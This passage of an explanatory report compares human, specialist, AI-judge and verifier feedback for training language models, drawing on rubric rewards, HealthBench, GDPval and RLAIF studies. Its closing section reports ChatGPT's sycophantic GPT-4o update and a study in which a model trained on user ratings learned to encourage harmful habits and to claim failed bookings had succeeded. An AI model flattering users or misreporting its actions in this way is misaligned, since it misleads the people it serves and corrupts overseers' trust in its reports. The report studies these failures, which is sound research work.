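| Everyday chat | Plausible | Shown | Shown | Unsupported, except for simple rules such as length |
| Mathematics | Plausible | Unsupported | Shown as a stand-in for a proof checker, otherwise plausible | Shown for final answers and formal proofs |
| Code | Shown | Unsupported | Shown as a stand-in for tests | Shown for what the tests cover |
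| Medicine and law | Shown | Unsupported | Shown in medicine with a rubric, plausible in law | Unsupported, except for questions with an answer key |
| Long computer tasks | Shown for finished files | Unsupported | Shown for finished files, less reliably | Plausible if a program can check the end state |
| Less common languages | Plausible | Plausible for everyday chat | Unsupported | Plausible for numbers and code |
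| Decisions with late results | Plausible | Unsupported | Unsupported | Plausible for past cases |

The marks reflect the evidence that each source can judge a kind of work, rather than its actual ability. Mathematicians can check proofs, but only a separate study would show how reliably they grade a model's proofs.

Crowd raters do well on everyday chat because the developer mostly wants to know what people like. In Lambert's example, a user is panicking about a presentation. One reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it, while a warmer one says the stress is normal and suggests a single run-through. Most people can say which reply they would rather receive, but no program can check this.

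In mathematics and code, AI judges get their best results when they replace a verifier, as with Milikic and colleagues' stand-ins for Lean and SWE-World's simulated tests. Researchers could measure both against a real checker. A judge's accuracy in marking ordinary written proofs is harder to measure. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes some that penalise faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, which an answer key would miss. It also cites work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions did better than using either alone.

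When a decision's results take a long time to appear, a specialist at least knows how similar decisions have turned out. A crowd rater doesn't, and although an AI judge may have read about similar cases, no evidence supports using either for these decisions. A verifier can only check predictions about past cases.

### Scoring a dosing question with a rubric

With rubrics, an AI judge can grade work that has no single checkable answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours.

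The reference answer calculates a full correction of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), a unit chemists use for dissolved salts. It then recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has seven criteria. In one version of the team's method, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is:

**reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria**

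One invented reply shows all the working and recommends the full 780 mEq. A second leaves out the working and recommends about 150 mEq over four hours, since a full correction that fast would be dangerous.

| Criterion | Weight | Full-dose reply | Short, safe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
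| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Explains what the blood results say about severity and caution | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| **Total** | **5.3** | **2.4** | **2.6** |

The full-dose reply scores 2.4/5.3, or 0.45, and the safe one scores 0.49. A reply that met every criterion would score 1, so training would favour it over both. But if the model wrote only replies like these two, a safe dose would get only slightly more reward than one five times as large.

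The instructions for writing these rubrics define a criterion as "essential" if a reply that misses it is invalid. Under the formula, however, a reply that misses the safe dose loses only 1.0 of the 5.3 points, and correct arithmetic can make up for most of that loss.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. A judge that recognises the overdose can then mark the reply down heavily, but the developer can no longer see how much each criterion counted. In both versions, the rubric is based on a reference answer, so if that answer recommends the wrong dose, the judge will reward it.

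### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o used each question's reference answer to write a rubric, with an average of 7.5 criteria. During training, Qwen wrote 16 replies to each question, and a cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, scored them.

The team tested the models on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop it, and its rubrics come from physicians. The model trained on one overall rubric-based rating per reply scored up to 31% higher than a model trained on ratings made without a rubric. Training the same way on 20,000 science questions raised scores by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test. Both gains are relative, so a 31% gain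 would raise a score of 20% to about 26%.

In a smaller experiment, the team separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with an AI rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
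| Judge with a physician's rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge with an AI rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric method beat the judge with no rubric by 12 points. Showing the judge a reference answer gained 7.8 points, about two thirds as much. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than the judge with a reference answer, but their scores differ by only 0.3 points.

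Rubrics written by an AI did about as well as rubrics written by physicians when the AI had a good answer to work from. A fixed rubric of four general criteria, such as concision and factual accuracy, did worse than rubrics written for each question. General criteria miss the details that make a good answer to a particular question.

The main weakness of the HealthBench results is that GPT-4o mini gave the rewards and graded the test. A model that had learned to write answers GPT-4o mini rates highly would score well even if physicians saw no improvement. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem because its questions have fixed answers, and the gain there was much smaller. Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells training data, so they have an interest in showing that this kind of feedback works.

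### How closely do AI judges follow physicians?

HealthBench adds or subtracts points for each criterion a reply meets. A conversation's score is the total divided by the maximum possible, and a model's overall score is the average across conversations. An AI grader decides which criteria each reply meets, so the scores depend on whether it judges replies as a physician would.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, describes a HealthBench file of 29,511 replies with 60,896 physician grades. These grades cover only 34 criteria that many conversations share. When the study used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's summaries, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. A grader that agrees with physicians on the shared criteria may still misapply the others, which often require more medical knowledge.

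Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) also tested case-specific criteria in *JHealthBench-L*. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. Two physicians independently judged a model's replies, and a group that included physicians then settled any disagreements. Nine AI graders' agreement with the settled verdicts ranged from 0.795 to 0.851, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the two physicians' agreement with each other was 0.756.

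The best AI grader was probably about as reliable as one physician, although the AI graders seem to score higher. The scores come from different comparisons. The physicians' 75.6% is how often they agreed with each other, which understates how often each was right, because two physicians disagree whenever only one of them makes a mistake. If their mistakes were independent, 75.6% agreement would mean that each matched the right verdict about 86% of the time (0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76).

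Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, found something similar in 82,500 yes-or-no decisions about replies to Chinese medical cases. Agreement averaged 0.772 between two groups of physicians and 0.759 between GPT-5.1 and those groups. But GPT-5.1 was much stricter, marking 37% of the criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51% and 54%. A developer who used it to decide whether a model was good enough would get a less favorable result than the physicians would give.

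The criteria could be wrong even if graders agreed on them perfectly. Zheng and colleagues also had physicians answer 285 of the cases, and other physicians judged that these answers met only 34% of the criteria on average. GPT-5.2's answers met 52% across the full set of cases, even though GPT-5.1, a stricter marker, graded them. The model may have been more thorough, or the rubrics may list things that a physician would sensibly leave out. In the second case, training on the rubrics would teach a model to write fuller answers than a physician thinks the patient needs.

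AI judges agree with physicians most on narrow, well-defined questions. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, reaches a similar conclusion but warns that most studies cover only one task and haven't tested the judge in live clinical work.

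Judging what an answer has left out seems to be harder than judging whether it is accurate. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared an AI judge with a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee on answers to eye-care questions. It measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa between the AI judge and the ophthalmologist was 0.788 for accuracy but only 0.436 for completeness. Between the two doctors, it was 0.664 and 0.572. So the AI judge agreed with the ophthalmologist more than the trainee did on accuracy, but less on completeness. Noticing an omission requires knowing what the answer should have included, which a good rubric lists.

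### Rubrics from another country

Translating a rubric doesn't make it valid in another country. One of the conversations that Hisada and colleagues adapted was about chest pain and came from Brazil. A model advised a user in Japan to call 119, the Japanese ambulance number, and not to drive. The reply scored 0.51 under the translated rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the version adapted for Japan.

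Eighteen models each wrote three replies to this conversation. None of the 54 replies met the translated criterion on calling an ambulance, which required a Brazilian phone number, but 48 met the adapted one. Training on the translated version would reward a model for giving that number to Japanese users.

For the same replies, verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria the team had reworded, compared with 7.3% when a grader marked unchanged criteria again. The models' overall ranking changed little between the two versions, so a developer comparing only average scores could easily miss these changes.

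Some of the faults came from the original rubrics. One deducted eight points for good first-aid instructions, and another both rewarded and penalised stopping the same medication. A rubric can be wrong, much as a software test can, and an AI judge that follows it will pass the mistake on to the model.

An AI model did most of the redrafting, and specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. That is encouraging for other languages, but Japanese has many speakers, and the team had eight Japanese physicians to check the work. For a less common language, a developer may struggle to find anyone who knows both the medicine and the local health system. The model may also write that language less well, and these results don't show whether an AI judge would detect this.

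### Work that takes a professional a day

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work such as legal documents, spreadsheets and engineering designs. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take an experienced professional about seven hours on average. For a public set of 220 tasks, specialists in the same occupation compared work by models and people without being told which was which.

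Specialists averaged over an hour per comparison, and 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. At typical US wages, those 109 minutes cost $86, excluding any vendor's charge. OpenAI therefore built a cheaper automated grader, based on GPT-5, to predict which piece of work the specialists would prefer.

The grader agreed with specialists 65.7% of the time, and specialists agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The measure gives half credit when only one side calls a tie. Choosing a winner at random would score 50%, so the grader beat chance by 15.7 points, about three quarters of the specialists' 20.8. The grader's score is fairly close to the specialists' partly because the specialists, who were judging style and layout as well as correctness, often disagreed with each other.

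The grader was weaker at judging work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own writing, but that may not be the whole explanation. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 all preferred GPT-4's replies to patients over clinicians' replies. These judges may all favour AI writing, or some of the AI replies may have been better.

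OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable. Some needed the internet, which the grader couldn't use, and three software tasks needed programming languages other than Python. The grader also had trouble with sounds other than speech and with some fonts. The agreement figures exclude these 12 tasks.

An average can also hide the mistakes that matter most. When specialists reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, they rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud. We can't tell from the 65.7% average whether the automated grader would catch these failures.

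GDPval covers only computer work that comes with full instructions and ends in a finished product. It leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, using a company's own software, or drawing on knowledge that professionals rarely write down. It therefore doesn't measure how often specialists agree with each other on those tasks, or how often the grader agrees with them.

### Occupations with and without benchmarks

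Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* looks at a wider range of jobs. It starts from a US government database of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. An AI judge matched those tasks to prompts from 29 AI benchmarks. Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five prompts match it. By that standard, only 924 tasks, or about 5%, are covered, and they belong to 208 occupations.

Computing has the best benchmark coverage, with 29 of 36 occupations covered, compared with 12 of 89 for healthcare practitioners. Coverage can differ just as much within a field. In law, the benchmarks include many tasks done by lawyers but hardly any done by legal secretaries or court clerks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

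Mercor chose its benchmarks in a way that makes the gaps look bigger. It acknowledges that an incomplete list of benchmarks lowers the estimates, and it capped the number from each group of occupations. It also looked for tests in which a model does a task rather than answers a question. That rule seems to exclude HealthBench and may partly explain the low figure for healthcare. Mercor sells specialist data to AI developers, so it benefits if they think there are gaps to fill.

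The map also measures benchmarks, not training feedback. A developer may have a private rubric or simulated workplace for a task that no public benchmark includes. Some benchmarks rely on grading that is far too slow for everyday training. In GDPval, for example, specialists spend an hour on each comparison.

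## Does cheap AI feedback train models as well as human feedback?

An AI judge that agrees with people 78% of the time might train a model as well as people would, or much worse, depending on whether the other 22% are random mistakes or consistent ones that the model can learn. Agreement rates don't distinguish between the two. A better test is to train two otherwise similar models, one on human labels and one on AI labels, and ask people which model they prefer.

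On short summaries and everyday chat, AI labels trained models about as well as human labels did. On questions with right and wrong answers, a weak AI judge made one model more popular but less accurate. Most published experiments used small models and judges from 2024 or earlier.

### Constitutional AI

AI feedback as a training method began with Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). The company wanted a chatbot that would refuse harmful requests, without having people read and label large numbers of harmful replies. So the researchers wrote a "constitution", a short list of principles in plain English, such as choosing the reply that is as harmless and ethical as possible.

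The model first wrote replies to harmful prompts, criticised them using a principle and rewrote them. It then learned to imitate the rewritten versions. Next, it wrote pairs of replies, and an AI judge picked the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. Those choices became the harmlessness labels.

People still labeled helpfulness, so the reward model learned from both human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues point out that Anthropic didn't directly compare the two, so it remained unclear whether AI labels could replace human ones.

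### Lee and colleagues' three tasks

Lee and colleagues ran that comparison with Google's PaLM 2 models. They trained the smallest one on three tasks, which were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in conversation and giving harmless ones. For each task, they trained one reward model on existing human labels and another on the largest PaLM 2 model's judgements of the same pairs of responses.

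In one example from the judge's instructions for the harmlessness task, a user asks how to embezzle money. One reply dodges the question and the other describes how to falsify the accounts, so the judge should pick the second as more harmful.

People then ranked the finished models' summaries and helpful replies. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first model in each row won.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful chat |
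|---|---|---|
| Trained on AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Trained on human labels against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

To measure harmlessness, raters marked each reply separately as harmful or harmless. They rated 64% of the starting model's replies harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels.

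Neither result in the last row of the table differs significantly from an even split, but that doesn't prove the two sources are equally good. An even result over 500 comparisons, for example, would be consistent with a true figure from about 46% to 54%.

The trained models also wrote more. Their summaries averaged 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, while the starting model's averaged 132. Lee and colleagues estimated that if the summaries had been of equal length, the win rate over the starting model would have fallen to 59% with AI labels and 61% with human labels. So a large part of the apparent improvement in summaries came from length with both kinds of labels. The correction made less difference to helpful chat, where both win rates were 61%.

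Reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human labels. They were right 74.2% of the time on summaries, compared with 79.3% for human labels, and 67.8% of the time on helpful chat, compared with 76.0%. People nevertheless liked the resulting language models about equally. A developer who had compared only the reward models would probably have rejected the AI labels.

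### Smaller judges and mixed labels

The largest PaLM 2 model agreed with human labels on summaries 78.0% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. Earlier research put agreement between human raters on this data at 73–77%, so the largest model agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other.

The smallest model's labels were still surprisingly useful. The summariser trained with them beat the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the one trained with the largest model's labels, and that difference could be due to chance. The smallest model's errors may have been random enough for the reward model to average many of them out.

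Lee and colleagues also had this small judge score summaries directly during training. The resulting model beat the starting model 74% of the time. Raters preferred it to a model trained with a reward model based on the same judge in 60% of direct comparisons, or 56% after correcting for length. The team suggests that training a reward model loses some of the judge's knowledge, and that direct scoring also avoids stale reward models.

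Small differences in the labels can matter too. Giving the largest judge a more detailed prompt and asking it to explain its thinking raised its agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%. Raters preferred the summaries from the model trained on those labels 59% of the time. The team warns that this compares only two models. The reward model trained on the better labels was less accurate, at 74.2% against 77.9%, so choosing the more accurate reward model would have been a mistake here.

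Combining human and AI labels didn't improve on human labels alone. A summariser trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained only on human labels, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Lee and colleagues suggest two alternatives they didn't try. A developer could train on AI labels first and then buy human labels on the improved model's replies, or could combine human labels with far more AI labels, since AI labels cost so little.

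These results are from 2023-era models on short, familiar tasks. On a fourth data set, of Reddit preferences, neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement after correction for length. Lee and colleagues say that labels from carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

### Copying the judge's answers

In most of those experiments, the judge was a stronger model than the one being trained. If the improvement comes from access to a stronger model, the developer could skip the judging and train on that model's own answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

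Many open models at the time first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. To reproduce this, the team trained several open models to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 chose between two answers, and the team trained each model on those choices with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The team trained other copies of the same models only by imitation, some on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts and others on GPT-4's.

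GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 805 new instructions with answers from an older version of GPT-3. Training on GPT-4's feedback usually raised a model's win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every model. Adding GPT-4's feedback to a model already trained on GPT-4's answers made very little difference. The pattern was the same with Claude as teacher and judge.

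GPT-4 judged answers in both training and the test, which should have favoured the model trained on its preferences over the one that had only copied its answers. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the feedback largely made up for weak training examples.

Having an AI write answers for a model to copy can also be cheaper than having it judge answers. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and each answer has 300. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, judging two answers in both orders, with a 61-token explanation each time, costs about 0.44 cents, while writing one answer costs 0.34 cents.

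This explains only part of Lee and colleagues' results. In their helpful-chat experiment with direct scoring, the judge and the starting model were the same, so no stronger model was involved in the training, and raters still preferred the trained version 66% of the time. But they never trained their small model on the large model's summaries, so they can't rule out that copying would have worked better for summarization.

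Sharma and colleagues also caution against applying their finding to human feedback. Choosing between two answers is usually easier for people than writing a good one, so it can make sense to buy comparisons from people and finished answers from a model. Developers seem to have moved in that direction. Manning, summarizing the synthetic data chapter of Lambert's textbook, writes that the most common use of such data is training on a stronger model's outputs, and that these outputs have largely replaced human-written answers in this stage of training.

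### Better liked but less often right

Raters can prefer an answer that is wrong, so in *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) asked them which answer they preferred and, separately, whether each answer was satisfactory on its own. A satisfactory answer had to be honest, harmless and useful.

The team at the Chinese company Tencent started with a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 and about 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English. They collected nine replies to each prompt and had GPT-3.5 compare them. People then checked 500 of its labels in each main category. Since the check left out ties, guessing would score about 50%.

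| Kind of prompt | Basic AI labels | With a check against the known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.13% | 82.21% |
| Mathematics | 55.55% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.05% | 78.05%, no check added |
| Reasoning, reading and summaries | 56.60% | 56.60%, no check added |

The judge was barely better than chance on mathematics and slightly worse on multiple choice. It tended to reward detail and good style even when the answer was wrong.

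After training on these labels, the model won 58.13% of comparisons with the starting model, counting a tie as half a win. But the share of satisfactory answers fell from 62.92% to 58.33%, and to 54.58% with more training. One test question asked for the line that follows a famous line of Chinese poetry. The starting model gave only the next line. The trained model recited more of the poem and added an explanation that was partly inaccurate, so raters marked the answer unsatisfactory.

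To address this, the team used answer keys where they existed. For mathematics and multiple choice, GPT-3.5 extracted each reply's final answer and compared it with the known one. Correct replies automatically ranked above wrong ones, and the judge ranked only the correct ones, by the quality of their reasoning. Pairs of wrong replies counted as ties. The team also added about 1,000 examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The resulting model won 56.87% of comparisons with the starting model, and 65% of its answers were satisfactory.

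These percentages come from only 240 test prompts. The starting model satisfied raters on 151 of them, the model trained on basic AI labels on 140, and the model trained with the new method on 156. On the 20 mathematics prompts, all three satisfied raters on five, even though the maths labels had improved by 24 points. Most of the gain came from multiple choice, where satisfactory answers rose from 12 of 20 to 15, and the rest from a few scattered improvements elsewhere.

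Li and colleagues also didn't train a version on human labels, so their experiment shows that these AI labels did harm but not that human raters would have done better. Human raters in a hurry might have preferred the fuller explanation of the poem too.

GPT-3.5 was a weak judge even by 2024 standards. In his course slides, *Lecture 7*, Lambert says that synthetic data only became useful for this kind of training with GPT-4-class models. Li and colleagues expected GPT-4 to reduce the problem but not remove it, because no judge could check every detail of a long answer. Current judges are much better at mathematics than either model, but a similar problem could appear wherever a judge can assess style more easily than accuracy.

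The costs in the paper show why a developer would want to repair AI labels rather than replace them with human ones. Basic AI labelling cost 0.32 yuan per prompt, or 0.35 yuan with answer checking. Human labelling, with three people on each pair, cost 6.3 yuan per pair, a little under 90 US cents.

The paper puts the price of human labels at about 150 yuan per prompt, but nine replies make 36 pairs, which would cost about 227 yuan at 6.3 yuan per pair. The main text doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a discount or from skipping some pairs. For all 18,500 prompts, human labels would cost about 2.8 million yuan at the price per prompt or 4.2 million at the price per pair, compared with about 5,900 yuan for basic AI labels. The AI labels are hundreds of times cheaper either way, although the answer keys also cost money if a developer has to write them.

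### Noisy people and biased judges

Both sets of results fit Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise is random variation, so ten raters comparing the same pair may split six to four, and another ten may split the other way. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as a judge always giving a little extra credit for bullet points.

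Buying more labels reduces noise but leaves bias where it was. If a developer wants to know what share of readers would choose reply A over reply B, then:

**expected squared error = bias² + variance of one vote / number of votes**

Suppose readers are evenly split between A and B, and an AI judge always puts the share preferring A at 55%. Its squared error is 0.05², or 0.0025, however many times the developer asks it. A single human vote, counted as 1 for A and 0 for B, has a variance of 0.25, so the average of 100 unbiased votes has an expected squared error of 0.25/100, which is also 0.0025. The table prices each vote at 17 cents, the amount Bansal and colleagues paid.

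| Unbiased human votes | Cost | Expected squared error | AI judge's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $4.25 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | $17 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 400 | $68 | 0.0006 | 0.0025 |

On a budget of less than $17, the AI judge is better value. Above that, human labels give a more accurate answer than any number of AI labels can.

Using both can be better still. If the developer averages the judge's 55% with the result of 100 human votes, the expected squared error falls to 0.00125, the same as with 200 human votes alone. But if the judge were off by ten points instead of five, the error of the average would be about 0.0031, and the developer would do better to use the human votes alone. The developer needs human votes to measure the bias and find out which case applies.

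The same reasoning applies to patterns that run through a whole data set, even though nobody buys 100 votes on every pair of replies. If bullet points appear in 10,000 pairs, individual raters' random preferences about them mostly cancel out, even with one vote per pair, but an AI judge's fixed preference for them remains, and the reward model learns it very precisely. This may be why Lee and colleagues' smallest judge did well despite its low agreement with people, while GPT-3.5's preference for detailed wrong answers did damage.

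Human labels are low in bias but not free of it. For instance, Lee and colleagues' raters favoured longer summaries. Some apparent noise is also real disagreement. According to the programme of ICML, a machine learning conference, one talk showed that raters often differ because they hold different views, not because someone made a mistake. If 60% of users want a blunt answer and 40% want a gentle one, collecting more votes would give a more precise estimate of that split, but a model that is always blunt would still annoy the 40%.

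### Sending the hard cases to people

If an AI judge is reliable on some prompts and biased on others, a developer can use human labels only where the judge is biased. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that decides whether a person or a model should label each pair of responses.

The researchers first collected about 10,000 pairs with both human and AI labels. This let them build many data sets with different mixtures of the two, train a reward model on each and measure its performance. They then trained a second model to predict a reward model's performance from the mixture. The system uses those predictions to choose which pairs people should label.

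Miranda and colleagues got better reward models from the chosen mixtures of human and AI labels than from either kind alone, and the method also worked on three other data sets. Prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex intent were among those that benefited from human labels. Perhaps the AI judge could handle the simplest prompts, while the most difficult ones were hard for the human raters too.

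This suggests that Lee and colleagues gained nothing from mixing human and AI labels partly because they didn't select which pairs humans would label. But the two results measure different things. Miranda and colleagues' main finding concerns the quality of reward models, and Lee and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better language model. The developer also has to pay for both human and AI labels on the initial set before the system can save any money.

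In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) instead look for the judge's mistakes. The judge, a language model, labels every pair of replies, and a reward model trains on those labels. The system then ranks the pairs by the reward model's score for the preferred reply minus its score for the rejected one. If the judge chose A but the reward model scores B much higher, the label is inconsistent with the judge's other choices and may well be wrong. People correct selected labels, the reward model trains on the corrected set, and the process repeats.

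Xu and colleagues report that this method matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort. They tested it on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. For the 92,000 summary pairs in the earlier cost comparison, 6–7% would be 5,520 to 6,440 human labels. At 67 cents per label, plus about $420 for a first round of labels from Sol, the total would be $4,100 to $4,700, compared with about $61,600 for labelling every pair by hand. This estimate excludes the cost of computing for repeated rounds of reward-model training.

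In a specialist field the saving could be millions of dollars, since 92,000 physician labels at $63 each would cost $5.8 million. But the 6–7% figure comes from nearly the same tasks on which Lee and colleagues had already found AI labels about as good as human ones. It is unknown whether 6–7% would be enough for medical advice or legal drafting.

The method can also miss consistent biases in the judge. If the judge always prefers the longer reply, the reward model learns to do the same, and its scores agree with the bad labels, so those pairs are less likely to reach a person. A developer can catch this sort of bias by sending people a random sample as well as the suspicious cases.

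*Targeting Misalignment* describes another way of choosing where to collect more feedback, based on conflicts between the reward model and the language model it is training. A conflict may mean that both models lack information about the question, so the system collects more feedback on it. The paper reports improvements on two tasks even when the reward model started out biased. Because the two models may have learned from different data, comparing their judgements could expose some errors that the reward model's scores alone would not reveal.

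Careful selection can save human labels even without an AI judge. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulated raters comparing 100 items, each with a hidden true value. Their best method paired items as a chess tournament does, choosing pairs whose outcome was hard to predict. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better. Real raters are less orderly than simulated ones. The method also needs each round's results to choose the next pairs, which would be slow with weekly batches of labels.

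### When the judge is no better than the model

An AI judge can also reduce the number of human labels needed to *evaluate* a model, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit to this saving in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025). Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model answers correctly. A judge marks many answers, and specialists mark a smaller sample so that the developer can correct for the judge's bias. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the judge's marks can at most halve the number of specialist labels needed, whatever correction method the developer uses.

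If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge is right about 90% of those answers, each makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers. In the best case, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers and also flags 100 correct ones by mistake. The 800 answers it passes are then all correct, but so are half of the 200 it flags.

Without the judge, the variance of each answer's score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, only the flagged fifth of answers remain uncertain, and the variance falls to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The developer therefore needs 56% as many specialist labels (0.05/0.09) for the same precision, assuming specialists check answers picked at random. At $63 a label, 1,000 labels cost $63,000 and 556 cost about $35,000. If the model and the judge were both right 99% of the time, the developer would still need 50.5% as many labels. An equally accurate judge that also made mistakes on answers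 it didn't flag would save less, and Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in their experiments than the proof allows.

The proof is about measuring a model's accuracy, not training it, so it doesn't contradict the 6–7% that Xu and colleagues report. Training on imperfect labels can improve a model if the labels are right often enough, but an accuracy figure has to be close to the true value. A developer who trains a leading model mostly on AI labels still has to find out whether it improved, and if no available judge is better than the new model, that takes at least half of the usual human checking.

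### What developers say about their own mix

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly name the sources of feedback without giving their proportions, so readers can't tell how many of the labels came from people. For example, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists both human feedback and Constitutional AI among its training methods, as the labelling vendor OpenTrain notes in a blog post.

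The makers of open models disclose more. Nvidia has trained its Nemotron models with both human preferences collected through Scale AI and feedback from language models, according to Lambert. Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 rely heavily on synthetic preferences. For SmolLM 3's reasoning mode, Hugging Face used a large Qwen model's answers as the preferred ones and a very small Qwen model's answers as the rejected ones. This costs even less than an AI judge because the developer skips the comparison and assumes that the larger model's answer is better, which is usually but not always true.

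These reports show that the recipes produce good models, but not how much each source of feedback contributed, because developers rarely retrain a model with only the source of the labels changed. Lambert knows of no study focused on the right balance of human and AI feedback across a broad range of work. He writes that human data hasn't disappeared from training. According to Manning's summary of his chapter, the remaining value of human data is at the edge of what models can do and in establishing which answers are correct.

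## Are the cheap sources the ones most open to influence?

The cheap sources are not consistently the most open to influence. Users' ratings cost a developer almost nothing, and they contributed to the best-known failure, in which ChatGPT became sycophantic. Automated verifiers are nearly as cheap to run, but a wrong sum fails against an answer key however persuasively it is presented. Specialists cost the most and probably resist influence better than hurried raters do, but there is very little direct evidence about them.

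### Users' ratings

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI later admitted that the new version flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. By that Sunday, the company had changed the model's standing instructions in response. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about a day.

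OpenAI believes that the new reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

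OpenAI's checks before launch didn't catch the problem. It had no test for sycophancy, the results of its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But that user trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it was likely to miss the same problems. OpenAI launched the model even though some of its expert testers said it felt slightly off.

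OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI's shorter account earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Some sycophancy may also come from the text a model is first trained on. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found sycophancy in models before any feedback training, although a later attempt to replicate this on OpenAI's models failed.

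In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, using only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit. Others asked the model to book a trip and tended to give a bad rating if it told them the booking tool had failed. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging the habits and claiming failed bookings had gone through.

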